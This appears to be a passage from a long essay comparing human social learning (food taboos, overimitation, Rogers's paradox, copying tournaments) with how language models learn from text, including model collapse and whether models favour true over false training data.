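The study cannot show that the taboos caused the fall in poisonings. Nearly every woman kept them, which left too few others to compare them with, and women may change their behaviour in other ways when they have a baby. The villagers may also have understood more than the word "copying" suggests. In a random sample, 58% of adults had suffered fish poisoning at least once, so the villagers had ample evidence that some fish make people ill. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* (2023) records detailed beliefs elsewhere in the country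 about which species are dangerous, on which reefs and in which season. Harm to an unborn child is much harder to observe. In *Adaptive Taboos*, a supplement to their study, Henrich and Henrich call the evidence an individual has of this harm rare and noisy.

Copying can also preserve useless rules. In South Africa's Eastern Cape, pregnant women avoided foods including fish, potatoes and peaches. Some believed they had seen the consequences of breaking the rules, such as ringworm in children, and this strengthened their belief. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports that nobody has established a link between these foods and the harms people feared.

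A practice can even be useful because people are wrong about it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that the cracks were effectively random, and that following them kept hunters from returning to places the caribou had learned to avoid. If he is right, a hunter who discovered that the cracks didn't show where the caribou were might have abandoned the ritual and caught less. The University of Notre Dame essay raises the general objection that cultural evolution favours beliefs that help people survive, whether or not they are true.

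### Copying steps that do nothing

Psychologists have built puzzle boxes to separate copying from understanding, which is hard to do in field studies. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) compared young chimpanzees with children aged three and four. An adult poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then used it to fetch a reward through an opening in the front. The poking did nothing, because a barrier inside kept the stick away from the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both actions. When it was transparent and they could see the barrier, they mostly skipped the useless step. The children copied both actions with both boxes.

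Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary actions overimitation. Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) tried hard to prevent it in children aged three to five. They first praised the children for pointing out unnecessary actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before opening it. The children then watched an adult open unfamiliar puzzle boxes and still copied the useless steps, even after they were told to leave out anything silly and when they believed the experiment was over. They copied much less when the useless step involved an object not connected to the part holding the prize. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as part of how it works.

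On that explanation, the children misunderstood how the box worked rather than ignoring it. An unfamiliar box often does have hidden parts, and an adult who pokes it on purpose usually has a reason. The result also fits the experiments mentioned earlier, in which children did not copy an adult's failed attempts and mistakes.

According to Henrich's summary of this research, overimitation increases with age when a problem is opaque enough, and people copy more from those who are older or more prestigious. They also copy useless steps when they are alone, which suggests that they aren't only trying to please the experimenter. People in Kalahari communities that lived by foraging until recent decades were at least as inclined to copy faithfully as Western undergraduates.

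Exact copying may also help children understand. In *Imitation as a mechanism in cognitive development*, four-year-olds from two cultures watched an adult lift objects to feel their weight and then sort them by weight. Some children did not understand the demonstration, and the study suggests that copying the lifting may have helped them learn the sorting rule. Children who copy the lifting feel the difference in weight, which they cannot do by watching alone.

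### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) asked whether a technology can improve even if the people improving it don't understand it. They gave people a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and told them to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel speeds up more easily if the weights are near the axle, and it gets a better start if they are placed so that its centre of mass helps it turn.

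Participants worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. Everyone after the first could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chains. The researchers also tested understanding by asking people which of two wheels would be faster, and later participants did no better than earlier ones. In another version, people could also pass on a written theory. The theories did not improve understanding overall, and they tended to narrow what the next person tried. Someone who inherited a theory about one of the two principles often learned less about the other.

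These participants checked what they copied. Each rolled the wheel down the track five times and received an exact speed, so the experiment shows that people can improve a design by testing it, even if they don't understand why it works. The cooks in Henrich's account had no comparable measurement of slow poisoning.

Critics think that the original experiment also underestimated understanding. François Osiurak and colleagues (2021), who believe that technical reasoning is central to human technology, partially replicated it and found that understanding did increase as the wheels improved. They see social learning as a source of ideas for people to reason about. The two results conflict on whether understanding grows along a chain, but in both experiments people did better by starting from a predecessor's design. Neither experiment suggests that each person works everything out alone, or shows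 that a technology can improve without anybody testing it.

### Whether newborn babies imitate

When Patel said that children begin by imitating, Sutton asked about the first six months. For many years the standard answer was that even newborns imitate. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore had reported this in 1977, contradicting Jean Piaget, who thought that babies acquired the ability later. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments, in which an adult showed infants aged 12 to 17 days a blank face, then put out their tongue, opened their mouth or pushed out their lips. Judges watched videos of the infants without knowing which gesture each had seen, and ranked the gestures by how likely the infant was to be copying them. Their judgements matched the adult's gestures better than chance.

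In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016), Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues ran a much larger test. They recruited 106 infants and showed them 11 displays at about one, three, six and nine weeks of age. Nine were human gestures or sounds, and the other two were a spoon poking through a tube and a box opening. They could then test whether infants put out their tongues more often after seeing someone else do it than after each of the other ten displays.

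The infants did so more often than after seeing the spoon or a pointing finger, but no more often than after seeing an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. This looks more like reacting to a lively face than copying a particular gesture. Testing nine gestures at four ages gave 36 chances to detect imitation. In 14 of them, the infants made the matching gesture significantly more often than in response to at least one other display, but they never made it significantly more often than in response to all the others.

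Requiring infants to pass all ten comparisons is strict, since a weak effect could fail one by chance. But Oostenbroek and colleagues also showed how the classic finding could arise without imitation. They found apparent imitation at one week and nine weeks when they compared tongue protrusion with mouth opening alone, as many earlier studies had, but not when they compared it with a happy face.

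Supporters of newborn imitation blamed the study's methods, and other researchers have continued to find the effect. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (Nagy, Pilling and colleagues, 2019) reported that 42 babies in their first few days copied tongue and finger movements. *Does neonatal imitation exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues) combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns and found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. None of the 13 methodological features it examined explained why the results varied so much, but the researchers' institution helped predict them. Either some laboratories do something important that nobody has identified, or newborns don't imitate and flexible analysis produced the positive results.

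A replication by many laboratories was still to come in May 2026. Imitation is clearer in older babies. *The development of play face mimicry* (2026) reports that babies reliably copy positive facial expressions from about seven months, or from about five months if they can hear a matching sound. Even at a year, babies often don't copy. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* (2025) reports that when about a hundred 12-month-olds had the chance to put a hat back on a toy pig, none did so before an adult showed them, and 17% did so afterwards.

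### Learning to imitate

To copy a smile, a baby has to know which muscles produce that expression without seeing its own face. Davis and colleagues call the general difficulty the correspondence problem. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks people learn a solution, but if newborns can imitate, people are probably born with one.

*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* explains Heyes's view that a baby learns to link the sight of an action with the experience of doing it, through the same kind of association that underlies much other learning. A baby can link the sight and movement of its hand closing by watching its own hand, but for facial expressions it needs a mirror or a parent who smiles back. Once the links exist, seeing somebody else make the movement activates the baby's own version of it.

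In *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026) tested part of this theory. Earlier research had found that four-month-olds whose mothers imitated them more also mimicked faces more, but sociable families might do more of both. The researchers therefore gave some four-month-olds a toy with a mirror and others the same toy with the mirror covered, for about 20 minutes a day over two weeks. When the babies with mirrors later watched videos of other babies' faces, brain areas involved in movement became more active than in the comparison group. But the facial muscles of the babies with mirrors did not mimic the videos any more than before.

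This supports the first half of the theory, that seeing and moving together creates a link, but not the second half, that the link produces mimicry. Two weeks of training may have been too short. The brain result also needs repeating, because 34 of the 52 babies in that analysis had no usable recording from before the training, and the researchers used their group's average instead.

Evidence from other animals is mixed. Davis and colleagues note that great apes usually reproduce the result of what they see, and seldom the exact sequence of actions. Apes raised by humans imitate better than other apes, as Heyes's theory would predict. However, *What's Special about Human Imitation?* objects that success in one kind of imitation did not carry over to others, although it should have if one general process were responsible. *Multimodal imitative learning and synchrony in cetaceans* discusses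 imitation beyond primates, in whales and dolphins, but researchers disagree about how new an action must be for copying it to count as true imitation.

### Copying an action and predicting a text

Sutton's view of the first months of life is consistent with the best evidence. The largest study of newborns found no imitation, and babies have to discover how to move their own bodies. If Heyes is right that babies build imitation from simpler learning processes, Sutton is also correct that imitation is not a basic one.

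Imitation can be important later in life without being a basic process, just as reading is. Children from the age of three copy so readily that experimenters struggle to stop them. The women of Yasawa learned nearly all of their food taboos from others, and they could not have learned them by trial and error instead, because one person's experience contains too little evidence about harms that are rare or slow. Sutton was therefore wrong about both groups when he told Patel that psychologists' accounts of learning contain "nothing like imitation", except perhaps in extreme cases.

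Even so, copying an action involves more contact with the world than predicting text does. Someone who copies a cassava recipe has to carry it out. If she washes the pulp badly, the bread is bitter or her family gets sick, and she can correct the mistake even if she never meant to test the recipe. A model that predicts the recipe in pretraining doesn't carry it out, so it gets no such feedback. If the writer left out the washing, training rewards the model for leaving it out too.

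The apprentice can also choose whom to copy. A girl can learn one complete method from her grandmother and change it later if she sees a more respected cook do something else. Pretraining instead pushes a model to match how often writers give each version of the recipe, as in the example of Australia's capital.

These advantages largely disappear with the slow poison. The bread tastes acceptable and nobody falls ill for years, so the apprentice gets no more warning from her cooking than the model gets from its text. She is safe if earlier cooks kept the right steps and she copies them faithfully. The model's prediction depends just as much on which steps they kept, and also on whether anyone wrote them down.

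## How much checking a community of copiers needs

Researchers who study cultural evolution use mathematical models to work out how many members of a community must find things out for themselves for the rest to copy safely. The best-known model, from the anthropologist Alan Rogers's *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), describes an imaginary species, the snerdwump, in which some individuals learn from the world and the others copy.

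### Rogers's paradox

A simplified version of the model has four rules:

- In each generation one behaviour is right. It earns a payoff of 1, and any other behaviour earns 0.
- Individual learners pay a cost c to study the world, and always find the right behaviour. Their payoff is 1 − c.
- Copiers pay nothing. Each imitates a random member of the previous generation.
- Between generations the environment changes with probability u, and everything the previous generation did becomes wrong.

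Let p be the share of copiers in the population and q the chance that a copier is right, averaged over many generations. A copier is right if the environment has stayed the same, which has probability 1 − u, and if the individual it copied was right. That individual was either a learner (probability 1 − p), who was certainly right, or another copier (probability p), who was right with probability q. So

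q = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pq],

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − u)p).

Suppose learning lowers a learner's payoff by 0.2 and the environment has a 10% chance of changing in each generation. Learners then always get 0.8, while copiers get q.

| Share who copy | Chance that a copier is right | Average payoff in the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
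| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.09 |

When copiers are rare they earn more than learners, so they have more offspring and copying spreads. It stops spreading when about 56% of the population copies. Both types then earn 0.8, the same as everyone would earn if nobody copied. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox, because people usually credit culture with the success of our species.

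The population would do slightly better, at about 0.82, if only a third of its members copied. But copying would keep spreading, because at that point a copier still does better than a learner. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) compare copying to cheating on a test and describe it as free riding that increases until it destroys its own benefits.

Rogers reached the formula by tracing each copied behaviour back through a chain of copiers to the learner who discovered it. In the example, 40% of copiers have a right behaviour that somebody discovered one generation earlier, 20% have one from two generations earlier, 10% from three, and so on, which adds up to 80%. More copying makes these chains longer, so the environment has more time to change.

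q has a different meaning in Rogers's original model. The environment there has only two states and is equally likely to be in either after a disturbance, so an outdated behaviour is right half the time. Because a right behaviour gains as much as a wrong one loses, outdated behaviours gain nothing on average, and q is the copier's expected payoff. The copier's chance of being right is (1 + q)/2, or 90% in the example. Rogers's equation for the final share of copiers still gives 56%, so the paradox does not depend on the simplification.

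### How few checkers are enough

The formula is easier to interpret if it gives the odds that a copier is right:

q / (1 − q) = (1 − p) × (1 − u) / u.

The odds that a copier is right are proportional to 1 − p, the share of the population who are learners and check for themselves. The odds also depend heavily on how often the world changes. If the chance of change is one in ten per generation, copiers will be right 90% of the time only if everyone they copy is a learner. If the chance is one in a hundred, about 9% of the population must be learners to reach the same accuracy, and if it is one in a thousand, about 0.9%. If nothing ever changes and copying is perfect, any share of learners above zero is enough in the long run.

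How much checking a community needs depends on how quickly the facts change. A few surveyors can supply everyone with the position of Canberra for centuries, but someone has to keep checking the price of coffee. Rogers doubted that many environments are stable enough for heavy copying to work well. For 90% of a population to copy and 95% of it to behave correctly, the environment could change only once in 162 generations on average, which Rogers put at nearly 4,700 years for people.

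If everybody stopped checking, the copiers would become less accurate gradually. In the example, 89% of the whole population is right at the point where copying stops spreading. Without learners, that share would fall on average by a tenth of its value each generation, to about 31% after ten generations.

### Copying first and checking what fails

Rogers left open the possibility that culture benefits people. If it does, he argued, the reason must be something the model leaves out. Among the possibilities he listed, people may prefer to copy those who are doing well, or may improve what they copy. Boyd and colleagues add that copying raises the average payoff only if it helps the population produce useful information. For example, a bowyer who starts with a good bow can make a small improvement to it, which is much easier than inventing the bow.

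The simplest change to the model is to let each individual do both kinds of learning. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) describes a strategy of copying first and learning individually only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. With the numbers used above, critical learners copy successfully in nine generations out of ten. In the tenth, they all notice that the old behaviour no longer works and find the new one, which reduces their payoff by 0.2. Everyone therefore ends up with the right behaviour, and the average payoff is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, compared with 0.8 before.

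Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Other strategies cannot displace it unless copying is very inaccurate or burdensome, or the environment is very changeable. In *Model 18*, a tutorial that simulates the strategy, critical learners almost take over the population even when individual learning finds the right behaviour only half the time.

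*Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) uses a related model to show why copying may be slow to get started. Copiers in the model look at several members of the previous generation, and try to learn a skill alone only if none of them has it. If one individual in a hundred can discover the skill, the first copier, looking at ten others, has less than a 10% chance of finding anyone worth copying. Once many individuals can copy, the skill becomes common, and copiers are more likely to find someone who has it.

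Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid who could copy their neighbours. With this spatial structure, pure copying could spread even when it pushed the average payoff below that of a population of individual learners. Critical learning usually solved this problem, but in some conditions pure copiers outcompeted critical learners.

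All these critical learners can tell that a behaviour is wrong without knowing which one is right, an assumption that Rendell and colleagues state for their model. That knowledge is itself a check against the world, and the models assume learners have it without any effort to get it.

If critical learners notice only a fraction f of their failures, the share of the population that is right settles at f / (f + u(1 − f)), where u is the chance of change. With u at 10%, 91% are right if critical learners notice half of their failures, 53% if they notice one in ten, and only 9% if they notice one in a hundred. If they notice fewer than about three in ten, the average payoff drops below 0.8, and the population would do better if nobody copied. A cook notices most of her mistakes if they make her bread bitter, but almost none if they make it slowly poison people.

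### A tournament that copiers won

The models so far compare a few strategies that their designers chose. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010, *Why Copy Others?*) instead offered €10,000 for the best strategy anyone could devise, and received 104 entries. The strategies controlled 100 simulated agents in a world with 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs, a few had high ones, and any payoff could change at any time.

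In each round an agent could innovate, observe or exploit. Innovating revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour the agent didn't know. Observing revealed another agent's behaviour and its payoff, with some errors. Exploiting meant performing a behaviour the agent already knew, and was the only way to earn a payoff. Agents that earned more had more offspring.

Innovating took one round, the same as observing, so copying had no built-in advantage. Even so, the winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying, as did the runner-up. When the organisers altered discountmachine so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists. Against the original, the altered version established itself only when each payoff had about a 50% chance of changing every round.

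In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent nothing new. Copying still won because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, which filtered the options for anyone who copied them. With the kind of payoffs the tournament used, the best of five random behaviours has, on average, about 2.28 times the payoff of a single random one, so copying an agent that has chosen among five is much better than trying something at random. In simulations without this filter, copying did badly.

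Good strategies spent little time learning, and did most of it just after payoffs had fallen. Discountmachine also gave less weight to old information, especially when the environment was changing quickly. These agents learned nearly everything they knew by copying, and they tested it whenever they used it.

The free riding that worried Rogers also appeared in the tournament. The winning strategies tended to earn the least when every agent used them. Populations of pure copiers kept their payoffs high only because copying errors sometimes introduced new behaviours. When the organisers removed these errors, such populations did poorly.

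Boyd and colleagues describe a real case of a useful copying error. In 1824 a Greenland hunter, Jens Reimer, fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak in imitation of a ship's rudder, hoping to keep the kayak steady enough to fire a gun. It didn't work very well. Younger hunters made even cruder copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The error helped because they tried out the result and found that they could now shoot from their kayaks.

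People also copy heavily when they can see what works. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that only 3.8% of entries had at least 50% new lines, and that half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the program leading at the time.

### Text models as copiers

Like Rogers's copiers, a base model does no checking of its own. It can still be accurate if enough of the people who wrote its training text had checked their claims, or had copied from people who had, but because its weights are fixed, it will go out of date. If each fact in a set has a 10% chance of changing each year, a model that started with all of them right would have about 73% right after three years.

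Adding a copier to a community doesn't harm the others as long as they keep checking. Harm could come if people check less because they can ask a model, and then write down its answers. In the formula, this raises p. Economic theory predicts that people explore too little when they can learn from others' exploration. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports that the evidence is mixed, although several experiments did find less exploration in groups.

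The decline might not be gradual. *Dynamical system model predicts when social learners impair collective performance* (2021) derives a critical share of copiers above which a group may settle on an option regardless of its merits. Farrell and colleagues' proposal to leave the checking to people and institutions therefore depends on those people continuing to check while they use the models.

### Model collapse

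The closest measured counterpart to a community that only copies is a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. The output got worse over the generations, and rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

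Much of the loss comes from sampling, which can drop rare facts but nearly always keeps common ones. If one passage in 1,000 mentions a fact and a model generates 1,000 passages, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If none does, neither the next model nor any later one can learn the fact.

Keeping some of the original text makes a large difference. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the original experiment was unrealistic because it discarded old data, which accumulates on the internet. In their simplified mathematical model, the error grows steadily if each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. If the data accumulates, the nth generation adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, so the total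 never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a regression model, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) replied that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different things, and that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that developers can prevent collapse by using even an imperfect checker to select which outputs to train on, much as critical learners reject behaviours that fail.

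Model collapse and Rogers's paradox have different causes. Rogers's copiers copy perfectly but go wrong because the world changes, while the models in these experiments go wrong because each copy loses something, even if the world stays the same. Keeping the original text prevents that loss, but correcting errors in the original or learning what has changed since still requires someone to look at the world again and write down what they find.

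### Old answers and reasons

Rogers's copiers can imitate only the previous generation, but text lasts much longer. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. A copier who imitated someone from 2021 would have the wrong name in 2023. A model trained on text from all these years could learn both names and when each applied. But old text can also mislead a model, because an outdated answer may remain more common than the current one for years.

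Unused knowledge can help a population when conditions change. In *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) analysed further simulations of the tournament. Populations that copied more knew more behaviours and kept them for longer, but performed fewer of them at any one time. The extra knowledge gave them alternatives when payoffs changed.

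The Polar Inuit of Greenland lost such a store. Boyd and colleagues recount that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, and that the survivors remembered kayaks but could not build them. They had none for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make them. A written description detailed enough to build from might have shortened that time.

Text can also give reasons, which the snerdwumps never pass on. A reader can't work out how to treat a new variety of cassava from a recipe that only lists the steps for a bitter one. If the recipe also explains that the steps remove cyanide, the reader can infer that a variety with very little cyanide may need less processing, and that skipping steps with a bitter variety is dangerous even when time is short. A reader can therefore sometimes adjust to a change before anyone has tested the new case,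 if the reason is correct. But a partial reason can hold a learner back, as it did in the wheel experiment.

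## Whether text preserves the results of other people's checks

A cook who tests a cassava recipe helps later readers only if the result affects what people write. The most direct way to preserve the result is to record the test itself. A programming tutorial, for example, often shows a program followed by its output. The computer determined that output, not the author, so a model can predict it reliably only by working out what the program does. The ship's temperature log mentioned earlier is another such record, as long as nobody miscopied or invented the numbers.

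Instructions can preserve the result of a test without stating it. For example, equal numbers of posts might recommend each of two fixes for a dripping tap, only one of which works. If 60% of the people who try the working fix recommend it in a new post, but only 10% of those who try the other do, new posts recommending the working fix will outnumber the others 6 to 1 after one round of trying and reposting, and 36 to 1 after two. The ratio stays at 1 to 1 if people repost without trying either fix, or if a method's harm develops too slowly for anyone to notice, as with gradual cyanide poisoning.

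Text can also preserve corrections. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a study linking a childhood vaccine to autism, and the journal later retracted it. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked a panel of chatbots whether vaccines cause autism (*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, 2026). All of them answered no, and most mentioned the discredited study. A retraction doesn't remove the original claim from existing text, so the chatbots probably answered correctly because so many people had written about the refutation. Developers may also have trained them to give this answer. When a journal quietly retracts an obscure paper, far more text may repeat the mistake than the correction.

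### Independent and copied witnesses

Agreement can be evidence even if no single report is very reliable. Suppose three people saw a traffic light that was either red or green, and each is right 70% of the time. If it was red, the chance that all three say "red" is 0.7³ = 0.343. If it was green, the chance is 0.3³ = 0.027. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that it was red by 0.343/0.027, or about 12.7. Someone who started with even odds should now be 93% confident.

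If the second and third witnesses only repeat the first, all three say "red" whenever the first does. The odds go up by a factor of only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and confidence rises to 70%, as it would after hearing one witness.

Independent agreement is even stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose three witnesses independently name the day a shop burned down, out of eleven possible days. Each is right with probability 0.7, and a mistaken witness is equally likely to name any of the ten wrong days. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and all three name the same wrong day with probability 10 × 0.03³ = 0.00027. If they agree, the odds that they are right are about 1,270 to 1.

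Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect in a language model. They invented a world of people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small model, on millions of short paragraphs expressing the experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

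The model was more accurate than the individual experts only when it gave its single most probable answer. When it picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to theirs. This is what frequency matching predicts. If 20 of 100 experts name the right town and the other 80 scatter their guesses over dozens of towns, the right one is still the most common answer. Training preserved the distribution of the experts' answers, and taking the most common answer filtered out the errors.

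The filter fails if people make the same mistake. In the earlier example, where 70 of 100 writers name Sydney as Australia's capital, the most common answer is wrong. Copying can also make a wrong answer the most common one. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that pretraining typically takes no account of where a text came from, so a model may learn the most frequent answer. If 200 websites paraphrase one reporter's mistake, that mistake can outweigh the reports of three others who each went to look.

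Abreu and colleagues point out that people often write most about what they know best, which can partly correct for shared misconceptions. If lawyers write most of the text about contracts, that text will mostly contain their answers, even if the public is wrong about contract law. In simulations where experts wrote mainly about their own specialities, a model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. But the simulations corrupted each expert's other facts independently, so they tested the value of specialists more than resistance to a misconception that everyone shares.

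A model can also combine facts that no single writer knew all of. One expert might know who designed a bridge, and another might know where that designer was born. On questions like "Where was the bridge's designer born?", a larger model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a method that relied on simple word associations. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it was right more than 60% of the time.

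### Why truth might be easier to compress

The training loss can also be read as a measure of compression. If the logarithms are in base 2, the total loss on a text is the number of bits needed to store that text using the model, and this number falls when the model finds a pattern.

A short program that multiplies can reproduce the right answers to 1,000 multiplication problems. If all 1,000 answers are instead wrong, each chosen at random from 12 possibilities, they take log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits each to store, or about 3,600 bits in total. Facts about the world can support one another as the right answers do. A railway timetable, a map and a passenger's diary each limit what the others can plausibly contain, but a misprint in the timetable must be stored separately. However, a consistent mistake, such as always adding one to the product, takes only one more line of code.

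This idea led to the experiments by Krestnikov described earlier, in which some models preferred right answers to random mistakes, but generally not to mistakes that followed one false rule. The preference looks much larger when the right answer is compared with a single wrong one, as researchers often do. On that test, a model with 86 million weights favoured the right answer 87.4% of the time. When Krestnikov added up the probability of every wrong answer the error generator could produce, the right answer's share was 59.0%.

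The two numbers differ because random mistakes are spread over many different answers. A model might give the right answer a probability of 50% and divide the other 50% among 12 wrong answers, at about 4% each. The right answer is then much more likely than any single wrong one, even though the wrong answers together are just as likely.

Larger models, with 474 million weights, showed how much the pattern of mistakes matters. A share of about 50% means the model only matched frequencies.

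| How the training text chose its wrong answers | Share of probability on the right answer |
|---|---|
| No wrong answers | 97.2% |
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% |
| By a pattern based on three digits in the problem | 48.8% |
| By a pattern based on one digit in the problem | 43.4% |

In the last two rows, the wrong answer was off by one of ten fixed amounts, and the digits determined which amount. The one-digit pattern was easier to learn and took the most probability from the right answer. Even then, the right answer held 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer in the text. Krestnikov also warns that the low share could reflect lower confidence in the right answer rather than a shift towards the false system.

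The experiments did not confirm that compression is the cause. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim, made in an early version of the paper, that models resist a false system more strongly the longer its description is. In one test, the false rule required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If length mattered, the right answer's share should have risen with the amount stored, but it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. Krestnikov also has no explanation for why the model slightly preferred the truth to a single consistent false rule in the first case, beyond noting that this rule introduced an error into only the first step of each solution.

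Random mistakes spread probability over many different wrong answers, and for someone who uses a model, this may matter more than any tendency to favor the truth. When the 86-million-weight models solved new problems by choosing the most probable token at each step, those trained on random mistakes got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained on a consistent false rule.

### Organised falsehood

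Scattered rumours resemble Krestnikov's random mistakes, and a propaganda campaign that repeats one story resembles the false rule. In a test with real text, Krestnikov replaced names consistently in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text did not prefer the originals. With the mathematical problems, the result depended on which kind of solution was more common. When solutions based on the false rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, a small model favoured the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

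Real lies are harder to keep consistent than a substitution rule. A government that invents a good harvest also has to make it agree with railway records, ration cards, private letters and registers of deaths. Krestnikov tested a similar situation by adding checks that linked the false results to other calculations. The smallest models then favoured the right answer in 71% of comparisons, up from 47%, and the largest in 61%, up from 51%. These figures are only suggestive because they come from the less reliable one-against-one comparison. They fit the idea that a falsehood is easier to detect if it has to agree with other facts, though a censor who also controls the other records can prevent this.

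If false statements tend to occur together, text also contains clues about which documents to distrust. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* looked for this pattern in articles whose events annotators had judged as having really happened or not. They marked about 2.1% of events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that errors cluster, because labels of this kind normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a merger fell through could count as "false".

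In the toy world built for the same study, the model first memorised facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones. "True" there meant the most common answer in the training text. If most writers in that text named Sydney as Australia's capital, a model that learned to judge documents this way would treat a page naming Canberra as unreliable.

### Facts that nobody set out to record

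Text can also contain facts that its authors never stated. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to recover a map of 50 large American cities from newspaper articles that were mostly about other things. They reasoned that journalists would tend to mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts. Their method had four steps:

1. Count how often each word appears in each paragraph.
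2. Compress the counts so that 300 numbers represent each word.
3. Use those numbers to calculate how similar the contexts of each pair of cities are.
4. Arrange the cities on a flat surface so that similar ones are close together, and compare the result with a real map.

The correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*, where 1 would be a perfect match. When 28 students in Memphis placed the same cities on a blank sheet, their average map scored 0.56. News stories often begin with a city and its state, so the state names might have revealed the locations. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the test with a much larger and more varied collection of text, using only how often city names appeared within a few words of each other, and found a correlation of 0.32.

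Gatti et al. (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that the 2009 method could not tell north from south or east from west. Researchers later solved this by comparing each city's name with direction words such as "north" and "east". According to *A map of words*, this largely reproduces the latitudes and longitudes of European cities.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, studied about 40,000 places around the world and showed that such methods can use a place's associations with other words as clues. The vectors of places further east were more similar to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of places further west were closer to the names of American universities. A formula fitted to places with known coordinates explained about half of the variation in location when it used fixed vectors for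 the words in a place's name, and about 87% when it used the internal activity of the language model Llama-2-7B. But when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the fitting, every method did worse there than guessing the average position. Much of what the formula picked up was which country a place belonged to. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that simple statistics about which words occur together are enough to produce map-like and timeline-like patterns inside models.

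The same techniques work on fiction. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (Avery, Goldstone and Jones, 2020) mentions an earlier study that reconstructed maps of cities in Middle-earth from Tolkien's novels. Tolkien kept the distances between these fictional cities consistent, so a reader or a program can recover them. Recovering a consistent structure from text is therefore not enough to show that the structure is real.

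### What people don't write down

Louwerse and Zwaan's data also show how attention distorts the record. City populations correlated strongly with how often the newspapers mentioned each city (between 0.61 and 0.85), more closely than with the students' estimates of population (0.51). But the *New York Times* sample mentioned Boston 1,679 times and Baltimore only 191 times, although Baltimore had more people. The students similarly overestimated Boston, putting it at about 1.7 million people, nearly three times its real size, but were almost exactly right about Baltimore. Some may have been thinking of Boston's large suburbs.

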